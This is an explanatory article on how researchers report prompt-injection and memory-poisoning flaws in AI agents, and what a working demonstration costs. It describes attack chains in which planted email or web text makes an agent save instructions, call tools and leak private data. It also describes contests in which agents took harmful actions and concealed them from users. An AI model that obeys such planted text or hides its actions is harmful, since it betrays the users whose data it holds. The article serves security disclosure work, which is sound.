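# Reporting AI agent vulnerabilities when a proof of concept is costly to build

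## How flaws in AI agents are reported and what counts as proof

Vulnerability reporting means telling a product's maker about a security flaw, usually in private, so that the maker can fix it before someone exploits it. A report on ordinary software often includes a proof of concept (PoC), which is code or a set of steps that lets someone else reproduce the flaw. Flaws in AI agents are harder to demonstrate this way because an attack can run through several components and more than one session, and it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A researcher can have good evidence of a danger and still need weeks of work to demonstrate all of it.

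An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, mail or a command line. The US standards agency NIST describes such systems as able to take autonomous actions that affect the real world (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Their tools range from simple file operations to running code that the model has just written (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Earlier chatbots could only produce text, but an agent that goes wrong can delete files or send the user's mail to a stranger. Many agents also have persistent memory, a store of notes about the user's preferences and working rules that carries over from one session to the next.

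### Prompt injection and the chain behind it

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it came from its user. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model itself, from indirect injection, in which the instruction sits in a webpage, document or email that the agent reads later. Indirect injection is more troubling for an office worker because anyone who can send an email can attempt it.

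In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model can't enforce that separation because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in front of it, including both the user's request and a stranger's email. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. So a researcher often has no faulty line of code to point to, and the vendor has none to patch.

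The researcher can point to a path from the planted text to some harm. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes five steps: a web address enters the session, the system fetches the page and adds its contents to what the model reads, the planted text changes the model's behaviour, the model calls a tool, and data leaves for the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reduces the path to a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, and vendors put defences at both. According to OpenAI, most attacks of this kind on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. When the model does comply, a further check looks for information leaving the conversation and either prompts the user to confirm the transfer or blocks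 it, so an agent can obey planted text without leaking anything.

One of the penetration tests (authorised attacks) that Eykholt and colleagues ran at IBM in 2025 shows how such a path spreads across a product. The target was an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub. An outsider with no right to change the code could file a bug report containing instructions that the web page did not display. The attack started when the code's owner, acting in good faith, tagged the report for the assistant. The assistant tended to give the bug report more weight than the code itself. Its command-line tool allowed some commands that could launch forbidden ones, and the environment in which it ran had access to internal storage. A fix at any of these points would have stopped or limited the attack, but none of them is the whole attack. The IBM team worked faster because it had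 the source code and a private copy of the product, neither of which an outside researcher normally has.

The steps can also happen far apart in time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that attacks are often planted and activated at different times and in different components. Of the 34 attacks they catalogued on memory or document stores, 31 take effect only when the agent later recalls the poisoned material. A test that stops at the end of the first session will miss those 31.

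An attack on an agent may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a claim about it needs a success rate, the share of repeated attempts in which the attack works. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email, disguised as routine office correspondence, that tried to make ChatGPT look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one particular wording of the user's request. A claim that an attack fails also needs repeated attempts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers had specially hardened. Stock attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, but attackers who could rewrite their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. A handful of failed attempts would have revealed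 very little about those weak spots.

### From report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The best-known description comes from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, whose *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into phases. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor. The vendor validates the report and ranks it against the others in the queue. This step, called triage, ends with a label (valid, invalid, duplicate or out of scope) and a severity. Next the vendor prepares a remedy, which the reporter can help to confirm. For an agent, the remedy may be a restricted tool or an extra confirmation screen instead of a patch. Publication follows, usually as an advisory, and finally whoever runs the product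 installs the fix. If the agent runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor installs the fix.

In its guide, CERT/CC warns that some reports give too little detail for the recipient to reproduce the problem. Such reports get no further than validation. CERT/CC also advises recipients to assume that anyone who has taken the trouble to write means well. If a reporter cannot reach the vendor, or a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report on and help settle the timing of disclosure. Until then, all parties keep the flaw secret under an embargo, which is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more people join it.

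Vendors receive reports through two main kinds of programme. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a published channel with rules for reporting flaws, and it doesn't pay for reports. HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, lists five parts: a statement of purpose, the scope, a safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules), how to submit a report, and how the vendor will evaluate reports. The other kind is a bug bounty, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) defines as a financial incentive for public researchers to find and report vulnerabilities in specific systems. CISA offers bounties as an optional addition to its disclosure platform for federal agencies.

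The difference affects what a researcher can expect when reporting an unfinished finding. A bounty programme has more reason than a plain disclosure channel to insist on proof, because it has to decide whether a report has earned a payment, though requirements vary between programmes. Some vendors have neither. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found no disclosure channel at 36% of them.

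### Four levels of evidence

A flaw report need not show that the flaw has harmed anyone. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy. They reserve the word "incident" for a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The sender of a flaw report does have to state how much of the path from planted text to harm they have seen, and four levels are enough to describe this.

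| Level | What the researcher has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An inference from the product's design or documentation | Any test at all |
| 1 | One step of the attack, observed | The rest of the chain |
| 2 | Most of the chain, observed in the researcher's own set-up | One or more gaps, each named |
| 3 | An end-to-end demonstration at a stated success rate | No step between the planted text and the harm |

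An end-to-end demonstration is a PoC that runs the complete attack against the unmodified product and shows the harm. Someone who rebuilds an agent and sees every step succeed on the copy is still at level 2, because the real product may contain a check that the copy lacks. Someone who has seen each step work separately, but never in a single run, is also still at level 2.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method of grading flaws, has an older, partly overlapping measure of how far to believe a report. CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* gives its three values. "Unknown" applies where people report effects but nobody is sure of the cause. "Reasonable" requires some confidence that others can reproduce the bug, and at least one effect that someone can verify. "Confirmed" requires a detailed report, a working reproduction or an acknowledgement from the vendor. Levels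 1 and 2 would mostly count as "Reasonable", while level 0 does not qualify even as "Unknown" because no effect has been observed. The four levels record only what the researcher knew when sending the report, but the CVSS value can rise later without any further work by the researcher. For example, a vendor can make a level 1 report "Confirmed" in an afternoon by checking it against its own source code.

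People often confuse partial findings with unverified reports, since both lack a full demonstration. In a partial finding (level 1 or 2), the researcher has observed some steps of the flaw and inferred the others, so the vendor has something to repeat. An unverified report (level 0) makes a claim that its sender has not confirmed by any test. It may look far more finished than a partial finding, with a complete attack story and even a script, although nobody has seen any part of the attack happen. "Unverified" here refers to the sender's own testing, because the vendor has not verified any report when it first arrives. An author can gradually turn a partial finding into an unverified report by presenting inferences as observations, such as writing "the agent leaks data" after seeing only that the agent obeyed.

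One weakness of the levels is that "most of the chain" depends on how the chain is divided into steps, and experts divide it differently. When two *Agents of Chaos* researchers separately listed the attacks in the same literature, one listed 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists. A level therefore means little unless the report also names the steps.

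### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI office assistant reads a user's mail, writes summaries, keeps a memory between sessions and can send messages. A researcher with a test account sends it emails containing planted instructions. In 20 trials, the instruction is to make a harmless change to the summary, and the assistant obeys in 12. In 5 further trials, the instruction is to remember a standing instruction, and the assistant saves it to memory once. According to the product's documentation, memory is available in every new session. The researcher therefore infers that a saved instruction could make the assistant send private mail to an outsider in a later session, but has not seen this happen.

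The chain has four steps: read, obey, use a tool, and send data out. The example completes the first three, since saving to memory counts as using a tool. It therefore reaches level 2, with one named gap, but without the single successful save it would be at level 1. The samples are also small. By a standard 95% interval, 12 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 78%, and 1 in 5 with a rate between about 4% and 62%.

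The gap is also wider than it looks. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) split a memory attack into three conditions: the system writes the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. They call the write "necessary but not sufficient". All three conditions must hold in the same attack, so the attack can't succeed more often than the least likely of them is met. If the true rate of saving in the example is one in five, at most one planted email in five can lead to a leak, however reliably the assistant later retrieves the memory and acts on it.

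Published measurements make the inferred step plausible. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, retrieved false memories led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations across models. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in one session, removed the source before the next, and found that agents followed the saved rule in 59–76% of later decisions. Neither range transfers to the invented assistant. Wang and colleagues counted only cases in which the rule had already reached memory, and their first session openly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which makes the attack easier than starting from a request to summarise mail. They also used the agent's decisions, such as which company to name as the payee, as a proxy for harm. In the example, private mail must leave the account despite any check the vendor has placed on outgoing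 messages, and an assistant that will alter a summary for a stranger may still refuse to send private mail.

A level applies to a specific claim, so the same 25 trials can support a stronger report of a narrower claim. The researcher has fully demonstrated on the real product that an outsider's email can place a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory, with a success rate of one in five. The claim that an outsider's email can make the assistant leak mail stays at level 2 until somebody runs the second session.

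## What it costs to build a working demonstration

In the invented example, the researcher still has to see the assistant leak mail in a later session. One run isn't enough, because the assistant saved the instruction only once in five tries and may ignore it afterwards. The researcher needs many trials, with accounts and permission to run them, and the vendor may change the product in the meantime.

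### Repeated trials

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This assumes that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the next. An attack that works 8% of the time needs about 36 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher who stops after 10 attempts has a 43% chance of seeing no successes, and may wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't work.

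| True success rate | Average attempts per success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 36 |
| 3% | 33 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 598 |

One success shows only that the attack is possible. Showing that it works more often than some threshold, such as the 50% in OpenAI's bounty rules, takes more trials. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed 14 or more times in 5.8% of 20-trial experiments, and 15 or more times in 2.1%. A researcher who runs 20 trials therefore needs at least 15 successes to show a rate above 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The 12 successes in 20 from the invented example are too few, even though 60% is above the threshold.

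Even an attack with a true success rate of 70% has only a 42% chance of reaching the 15 successes in 20 trials that this test requires. If the true rate is 60%, the researcher needs roughly 150 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%.

### Chains of several steps

If an attack has three steps that each work 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 70% per step, it works about 34% of the time. An attack can therefore fail in most complete runs even when a researcher has seen each step usually work.

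This multiplication also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A model that has obeyed the planted text once in a session may be more likely to obey it again. With each step at 80%, the chain could work anywhere from 40% of the time, if no two steps ever failed in the same run, to 80%, if they always failed together. The researcher can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only in runs where the earlier steps succeeded, but each early failure then uses up a run without producing data on the later steps.

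Suppose the invented assistant saves the instruction from one email in five, and a later session leaks mail two times in five when the instruction is in memory. One email followed by one later session then produces a leak 8% of the time, which is the 36-trial case. The researcher also has to clear the assistant's memory between trials, because an instruction left over from one trial could produce a false success in a later one.

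Persistent memory reduces the number of sessions needed to see one complete leak, because once an instruction is in memory, the researcher can test it in several later sessions. With about 14 first sessions and 6 later ones, the researcher would see a complete leak roughly nine times in ten. That would prove the leak can happen, but 20 sessions would give a poor estimate of how often one email causes it.

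### How far the independence assumption holds

In Anthropic's measurements, repeated attacks succeeded less often than predicted by the simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical document published with the model) that a single attack on a version that operates a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the combined success rate would reach 78.6% by about the eighth attempt, but the tested attacks reached it at the 200th. For the earlier Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

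The likely explanation is that the averages mix easy targets with hard ones. Attacks on easy targets succeed within the first few attempts, and the remaining attempts go to targets where attacks rarely succeed. A researcher testing one scenario on one product doesn't know which kind of target it is. After 36 failures, the attack may still work 8% of the time, or it may never work in that setting.

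Varying the wording helps only if the variations differ in substance, so 36 rewordings of a single trick are worth fewer than 36 independent trials. Help Net Security described a study of automated attack tools in which one tool collected 7,132 working attacks against a small model. The researchers found that such tools tend to reuse a trick once it works, and that their checks for variety measure differences in wording. One tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

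### Attempts per success in large contests

Two public contests suggest how many attempts a successful attack on an agent takes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on simulated agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. In a later contest, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about one in 31 (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

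The two figures are hard to compare because the contests tested different things. The 2025 contest included direct injection and counted many kinds of policy violation. The later contest tested only indirect injection, and in nearly every scenario an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates in the later contest ranged from one in 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro to one in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded once in 21 attempts against agents that use ordinary tools, as the invented mail assistant does, and once in 40 against coding agents.

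An outside researcher would probably find the work harder than these averages suggest. Contestants in the later contest could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers supplied the agents, connected services and automatic judging. With this setup provided, the $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack. However, the averages include many novices, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

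The number of attempts needed to produce a working attack can depend heavily on the target model. Security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Gray Swan benchmark results for a newer set of models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers broke Opus 5 on the first attempt in 0.2% of cases and within 15 attempts in 2.0%. They broke OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases.

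Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from these contests and found that many did not work reliably even on the model they had originally broken. Attacks on the more robust Claude and GPT models succeeded again in at least half of the reruns. A researcher who stops at the first success may therefore send the vendor an attack that fails when the vendor tries it.

### Why a low rate can still matter

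An attacker can try the same email on many people without first measuring how often the attack works. If it works 0.5% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users can expect five victims. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one victim is over 99%. A researcher running 200 trials of the same attack would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

The 99% figure assumes that each copy of the email succeeds or fails independently, though the expected number of victims doesn't. If the vendor's filter recognises the email, it may block all 1,000 copies at once. Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less about their targets. They still consider even low rates a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

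### Accounts, bans and other people's data

To demonstrate an attack by email, a researcher needs an account for the attacker, another for the victim and somewhere to receive the leaked data. The researcher has to control all three, because disclosure programmes commonly forbid touching other people's data. This makes the test slower and less realistic. A new mailbox holds no private mail, so the researcher has to fill it with invented contracts and payslips, and the assistant may behave differently there than in an inbox with ten years of real correspondence. If the attack also involves a calendar or a file store, each service needs its own login and permissions, and a way to reset it between trials.

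Some products are easier for outsiders to test. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested a coding assistant that anyone could use to refine an attack in their own GitHub repository, and it posted detailed comments even when the attack failed. An office assistant that ignores the planted text gives the researcher far less information for improving the attack.

Repeated testing can also get an account banned. A vendor's abuse team may mistake an account that receives 40 malicious emails in a day for an attacker's. The researcher then loses the subscription and anything the experiment had built up in the account, such as saved memories and connected services. A vendor that offers a safe harbour may still close the account.

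### Updates that break a working attack

If an attack takes weeks to demonstrate, the model may change and the attack may stop working before the demonstration is finished. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks on two Google models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If the model changed halfway through a set of trials, a researcher would have to start again and couldn't combine the results from before and after.

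The vendor can cause the same trouble by changing only the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 alone and no successes in 129 scenarios with the additional checks in Anthropic's products. An outside researcher may mistake the effect of a new safeguard for bad luck, so they need to record the date and product version of every trial.

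Researchers who attack ordinary software can often keep an old version on their own machine. Google's kernelCTF, a bounty programme for Linux exploits, also provides live targets and promises at least a month's notice before changing their versions. Researchers have no old copy to return to when an assistant runs only on its vendor's servers.

### Fees and the measured cost of exploits

AI companies have published what it costs to have their models turn a flaw in ordinary software into a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do what an attacker wants. These figures show how much of the expense comes from demonstrating a flaw's harm after finding it, although they do not directly measure the cost of attacks on agents.

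*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in March, reports on the cost of both finding and exploiting flaws. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws they had reported to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and asked the model to build attacks that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment where the team had removed some browser protections, including the sandbox, which separates a compromised browser from the rest of the computer. The cost of about $2,000 per exploit therefore did not cover a complete attack on the browser people use. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Checking findings by hand had already become a bottleneck. While the team was validating and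 submitting its first flaw, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked for the findings in bulk.

Smaller targets were much cheaper to exploit. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Together they built more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, most in under an hour. Each Opus 4.5 run had a spending limit of about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost $50, or closer to $150 including the other parallel runs. Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox, and that the exploits relied on known gaps in its protections.

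The cost of a successful run can be a very misleading guide to the cost of a demonstration. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the OpenBSD operating system in which the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. It was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw. An estimate for an agent attack has to include failed runs for the same reason.

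By June 2026 AI models could build complete attacks on much harder software. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the security patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to work backwards to an attack. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws, crashing the system each time, for about $2,200, or $120 each. It also built eight full attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, some 16 times the cost of a crash. As in the Firefox work, most of the money went on the last part of the chain, which partial findings usually lack.

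A working attack also sells for far more than a bug alone. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million in 2024 for unknown iPhone flaws, and prices that high are for a reliable attack that works under real conditions.

The latest results come from OpenAI's tests on Linux. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an October run that cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. The system started with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), OpenAI regards these costs as an upper limit because it expects better tools to lower them.

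The cost of exploiting the same target has fallen quickly. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that a July run with an earlier model produced 166 Linux exploits for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The October price was 59% lower, even though developers had spent those three months strengthening the code. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, it built working exploits 181 times, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's listed price per token is five times as high, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. If both models used about the same number of tokens, the cost per exploit fell roughly 18-fold between March and April. Across different targets, the larger projects have still cost between $1,000 and $3,000 per exploit, but in March that paid for a crude attack on a browser without its sandbox,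 and by October it paid for full control of a standard Linux system.

### What AI assistance leaves to the researcher

Much of that saving carries over to work on agents. A model can build the test environment, write variations of planted text, run them and sort the logs. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used a model to set up a large automated testing lab in less than a day, a job they estimate would normally take at least several weeks. Set-up still fails fairly often. *FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, that reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws at an average of $2.77 each. CVE-GENIE couldn't get the environment running in 110 cases, and it hit its limit on time or money in 198.

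Human time remains a large part of the cost. Xakep's *Специалист создал эксплоит для Chrome с помощью Claude Opus* (2026) reports that Mohan Pedhapati, the technical head of the security firm Hacktron, used Opus 4.6 to build an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The fees came to $2,283, and he spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. At $80 an hour, that time would add $1,600.

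The results need checking too. In an early part of OpenAI's Linux work, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one assigned. Others publish PoCs without checking them. After the makers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of PoCs that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to test each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026).

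AI helps much less with access. Heelan argues that AI is well suited to building exploits because an agent can search for a solution offline and a program can check the answer quickly. Progress is harder when the search must happen in a live environment where one wrong action ends it for good. Heelan was writing about intruders inside a company's network, but a researcher testing a hosted assistant is in much the same position, because the product runs only on the vendor's servers and a ban can end the work. The researcher can build a copy and have AI attack it thousands of times, but success on the copy still leaves the finding at level 2.

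Not every researcher can use the strongest tools. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI keeps the most powerful defensive functions of GPT-5.6 for members of a trusted-access programme, and Xiao and colleagues had to switch off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models to measure what the models could do. Even with the most capable model, a researcher still needs permission to test someone else's account.

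### Pricing the invented example

A full test of the invented assistant might take 60 hours. At $80 an hour, that is $4,800, and $1,200 in fees brings the total to $6,000. The breakdown below is an assumption, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up accounts, invented mail and a server to receive the leak | 12 | $960 |
| Rewording the planted text until a complete attack works | 16 | $1,280 |
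| Running 100 complete trials at 12 minutes each | 20 | $1,600 |
| Checking logs and documenting the result | 12 | $960 |
| Three accounts at $200 a month for two months | – | $1,200 |
| **Total** | **60** | **$6,000** |

Even if AI did all the rewording, checking and documenting for free, the demonstration would cost $3,760. A model update during the trials could add $1,600, and a banned account would add new fees and more set-up time. For comparison, Google paid the security firm Zenity a $1,000 bounty after Zenity reported flaws in Chrome's AI agent in 2026, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*.

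The researcher might also pay for the trials and find a low success rate. If the true rate is 8%, the researcher can expect about 8 leaks in 100 trials, which is consistent with a rate between about 4% and 15%. That result would fully demonstrate serious harm but still fall far short of a 50% threshold.

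## What disclosure standards and bug bounty programmes require

The researcher testing the invented mail assistant doesn't have to spend $6,000 before reporting a potential flaw. The main disclosure standards allow such reports, and none requires a working exploit. Bug bounties for AI products require much more evidence, and what counts as proof varies by programme.

### General standards

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, is written for vendors, so it mostly covers how to receive a report and has few requirements for the sender. Under the first edition, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), a report describes the affected product and how to trigger the potential flaw, and it "may include" proof-of-concept code. A vendor that can't complete its assessment should ask the finder for more information. ISO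 expected the amount needed to vary by case.

ISO's *Information technology* (2020), the current text, is the European adoption of a second edition from 2018. It defines a reporter as anyone who notifies a vendor or coordinator of a potential vulnerability. The role has no special requirements, so amateurs and ordinary users qualify. A vendor's disclosure policy must name a preferred way to make contact. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the policy also list what reports should contain.

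The second edition also changed the definition of a vulnerability from a weakness "that can be exploited" (2014) to behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit security policy (2018). The change helps people who report agent vulnerabilities. An assistant that saves a stranger's instruction to the memory it keeps for its user arguably violates an implicit policy, even if nobody has used the instruction to steal mail. A revision of ISO (2018) has been under way since September 2025, so the definition may change again.

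CERT/CC comes closer to asking for proof. *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* lists PoC code or instructions for reproducing the flaw, along with the exact product version, how the reporter found the flaw, and its impact in an attack. Reports that lack detail may be delayed or rejected, but written instructions satisfy the PoC item, and the researcher in the example could write them today.

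CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises people who receive reports to presume each one credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it. CERT/CC would rather do some extra work on a bad report than reject a good one. The guidance lists six signs of credibility, one of which is proof-of-concept code or steps to reproduce the flaw. Others include a clear attack scenario and an impact that the reporter neither exaggerates nor understates. Analysts weigh these signs against each other without adding up a score.

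CERT/CC also separates the existence of a flaw from its claimed impact, and asks analysts to judge whether the flaw's existence is credible. This helps a level 2 report, because its missing step usually concerns the impact. A level 0 report is less likely to be judged credible, because vague preconditions, extraordinary claims without matching evidence, and pages of raw tool output count against it.

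If the recipient of a report can't reproduce the flaw, CERT/CC recommends that they promptly tell the reporter what they tried and put the report on hold while waiting for an answer. When the conditions are hard to recreate, the recipient can give weight to the reporter's reputation, though this is little help to a newcomer. According to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, CERT/CC may be able to test a flaw independently if the vendor and the reporter disagree about its existence or severity.

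CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which US federal agencies can adapt, asks researchers to notify the agency as soon as possible after discovering a "real or potential security issue". It recommends a detailed description of the steps needed to reproduce the flaw and calls proof-of-concept scripts or screenshots "helpful". Researchers must not send large numbers of low-quality reports.

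In July 2026 CISA and the US National Security Agency, with Japanese, Dutch and British partners, published similar advice for software makers and online services in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They recommend that vendors publish both a minimum and an ideal standard for reports. Their example of a minimum is a summary of the vulnerability or a PoC. An ideal report has a PoC cut down to its essentials, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. A vendor that adopted both standards could accept a partial finding without lowering its standard for a good report.

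The CVE Program gives publicly disclosed flaws a standard identifier, a CVE ID, through a network of numbering authorities that includes many vendors. Under the 2024 rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, an authority should assign an ID if it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, if the flaw is or will be public, and if the product falls within the authority's scope. They also barred authorities from basing that decision solely on the type of technology, including AI, and allowed an authority of last resort to assign an ID if the vendor's own authority declined. The current version, CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* (2026), took effect on 25 August.

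The CVE Program sets additional requirements in a six-month pilot for numbering authorities that do frontier AI research. It requires reproducible evidence and human validation, and wants participants to validate severity where practical.

| Text | Status of a working exploit | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2014 edition | Optional | The product and how to trigger the flaw |
| ISO, 2018 edition | Not a condition for reporting | Whatever the vendor's policy lists |
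| CERT/CC guide | One of two options | PoC code or instructions |
| CISA template | Preferred | Steps to reproduce the flaw |
| CISA and partners, July 2026 | Part of an ideal report | At least a summary or a PoC |
| CVE rules of 2024, as quoted by Semgrep | Not mentioned in the test for an ID | Reasonable evidence |

Under most of these texts, a report should include a way to repeat what the researcher saw, but none of the requirements in the table includes a success rate. The rate matters for agents because correct steps may not work every time. If the invented assistant saves a planted instruction one time in five, a vendor who follows the researcher's steps once has an 80% chance of not seeing it happen, and could wrongly conclude that the report is mistaken.

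### What 264 AI vendors accept

Vendors can set stricter terms than the standards do. The study by Piao and colleagues is the broadest measurement of what AI vendors ask for. It covered 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. The team searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, in which websites state how to report flaws, and found a reporting channel at 168 companies. They sorted the text of those companies' policies into 15 elements, such as scope and safe harbour. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (kappa 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived copies of the policies to trace changes between 2018 and August 2025.

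Bug bounties were the most common reporting channel, offered by 40% of vendors. Another 16% had a VDP, 8% gave only a contact address, and the remaining 36% had no channel. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Companies that provide AI models did best, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

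Many products combine one company's application with another company's model, so a researcher may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or disclose whose model they use. In a chain like the one in the invented example, the model's maker could be responsible for the model's obedience, and the application's maker for the memory.

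The vendors that mentioned AI flaws were far more willing to accept some descriptions than others. In the table below, jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its own safety rules.

| Flaw as the policy describes it | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
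| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In a sample of 264 vendors, only 10 policies put prompt injection in scope, which was 71% of the policies that mentioned it. Vendors were most consistent when a policy named the security goal that an attack defeats. Piao and colleagues think this supports the view that a leak of user data is a vulnerability whatever technique caused it.

A researcher could therefore improve a report's chances by describing the boundary that the attack crosses, but a partial finding may not reach that boundary. In the invented example, the researcher can't accurately call the saved instruction a data access flaw, because no private mail has left the account. It is accurately described as prompt injection with a lasting effect, which belongs to a category that some vendors exclude.

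Vendors also gave reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Five cited poor reproducibility, and seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour. A researcher with a partial finding on an agent can face all three objections at once, because the harm is inferred, the attack works only sometimes, and the agent is supposed to read mail and remember things.

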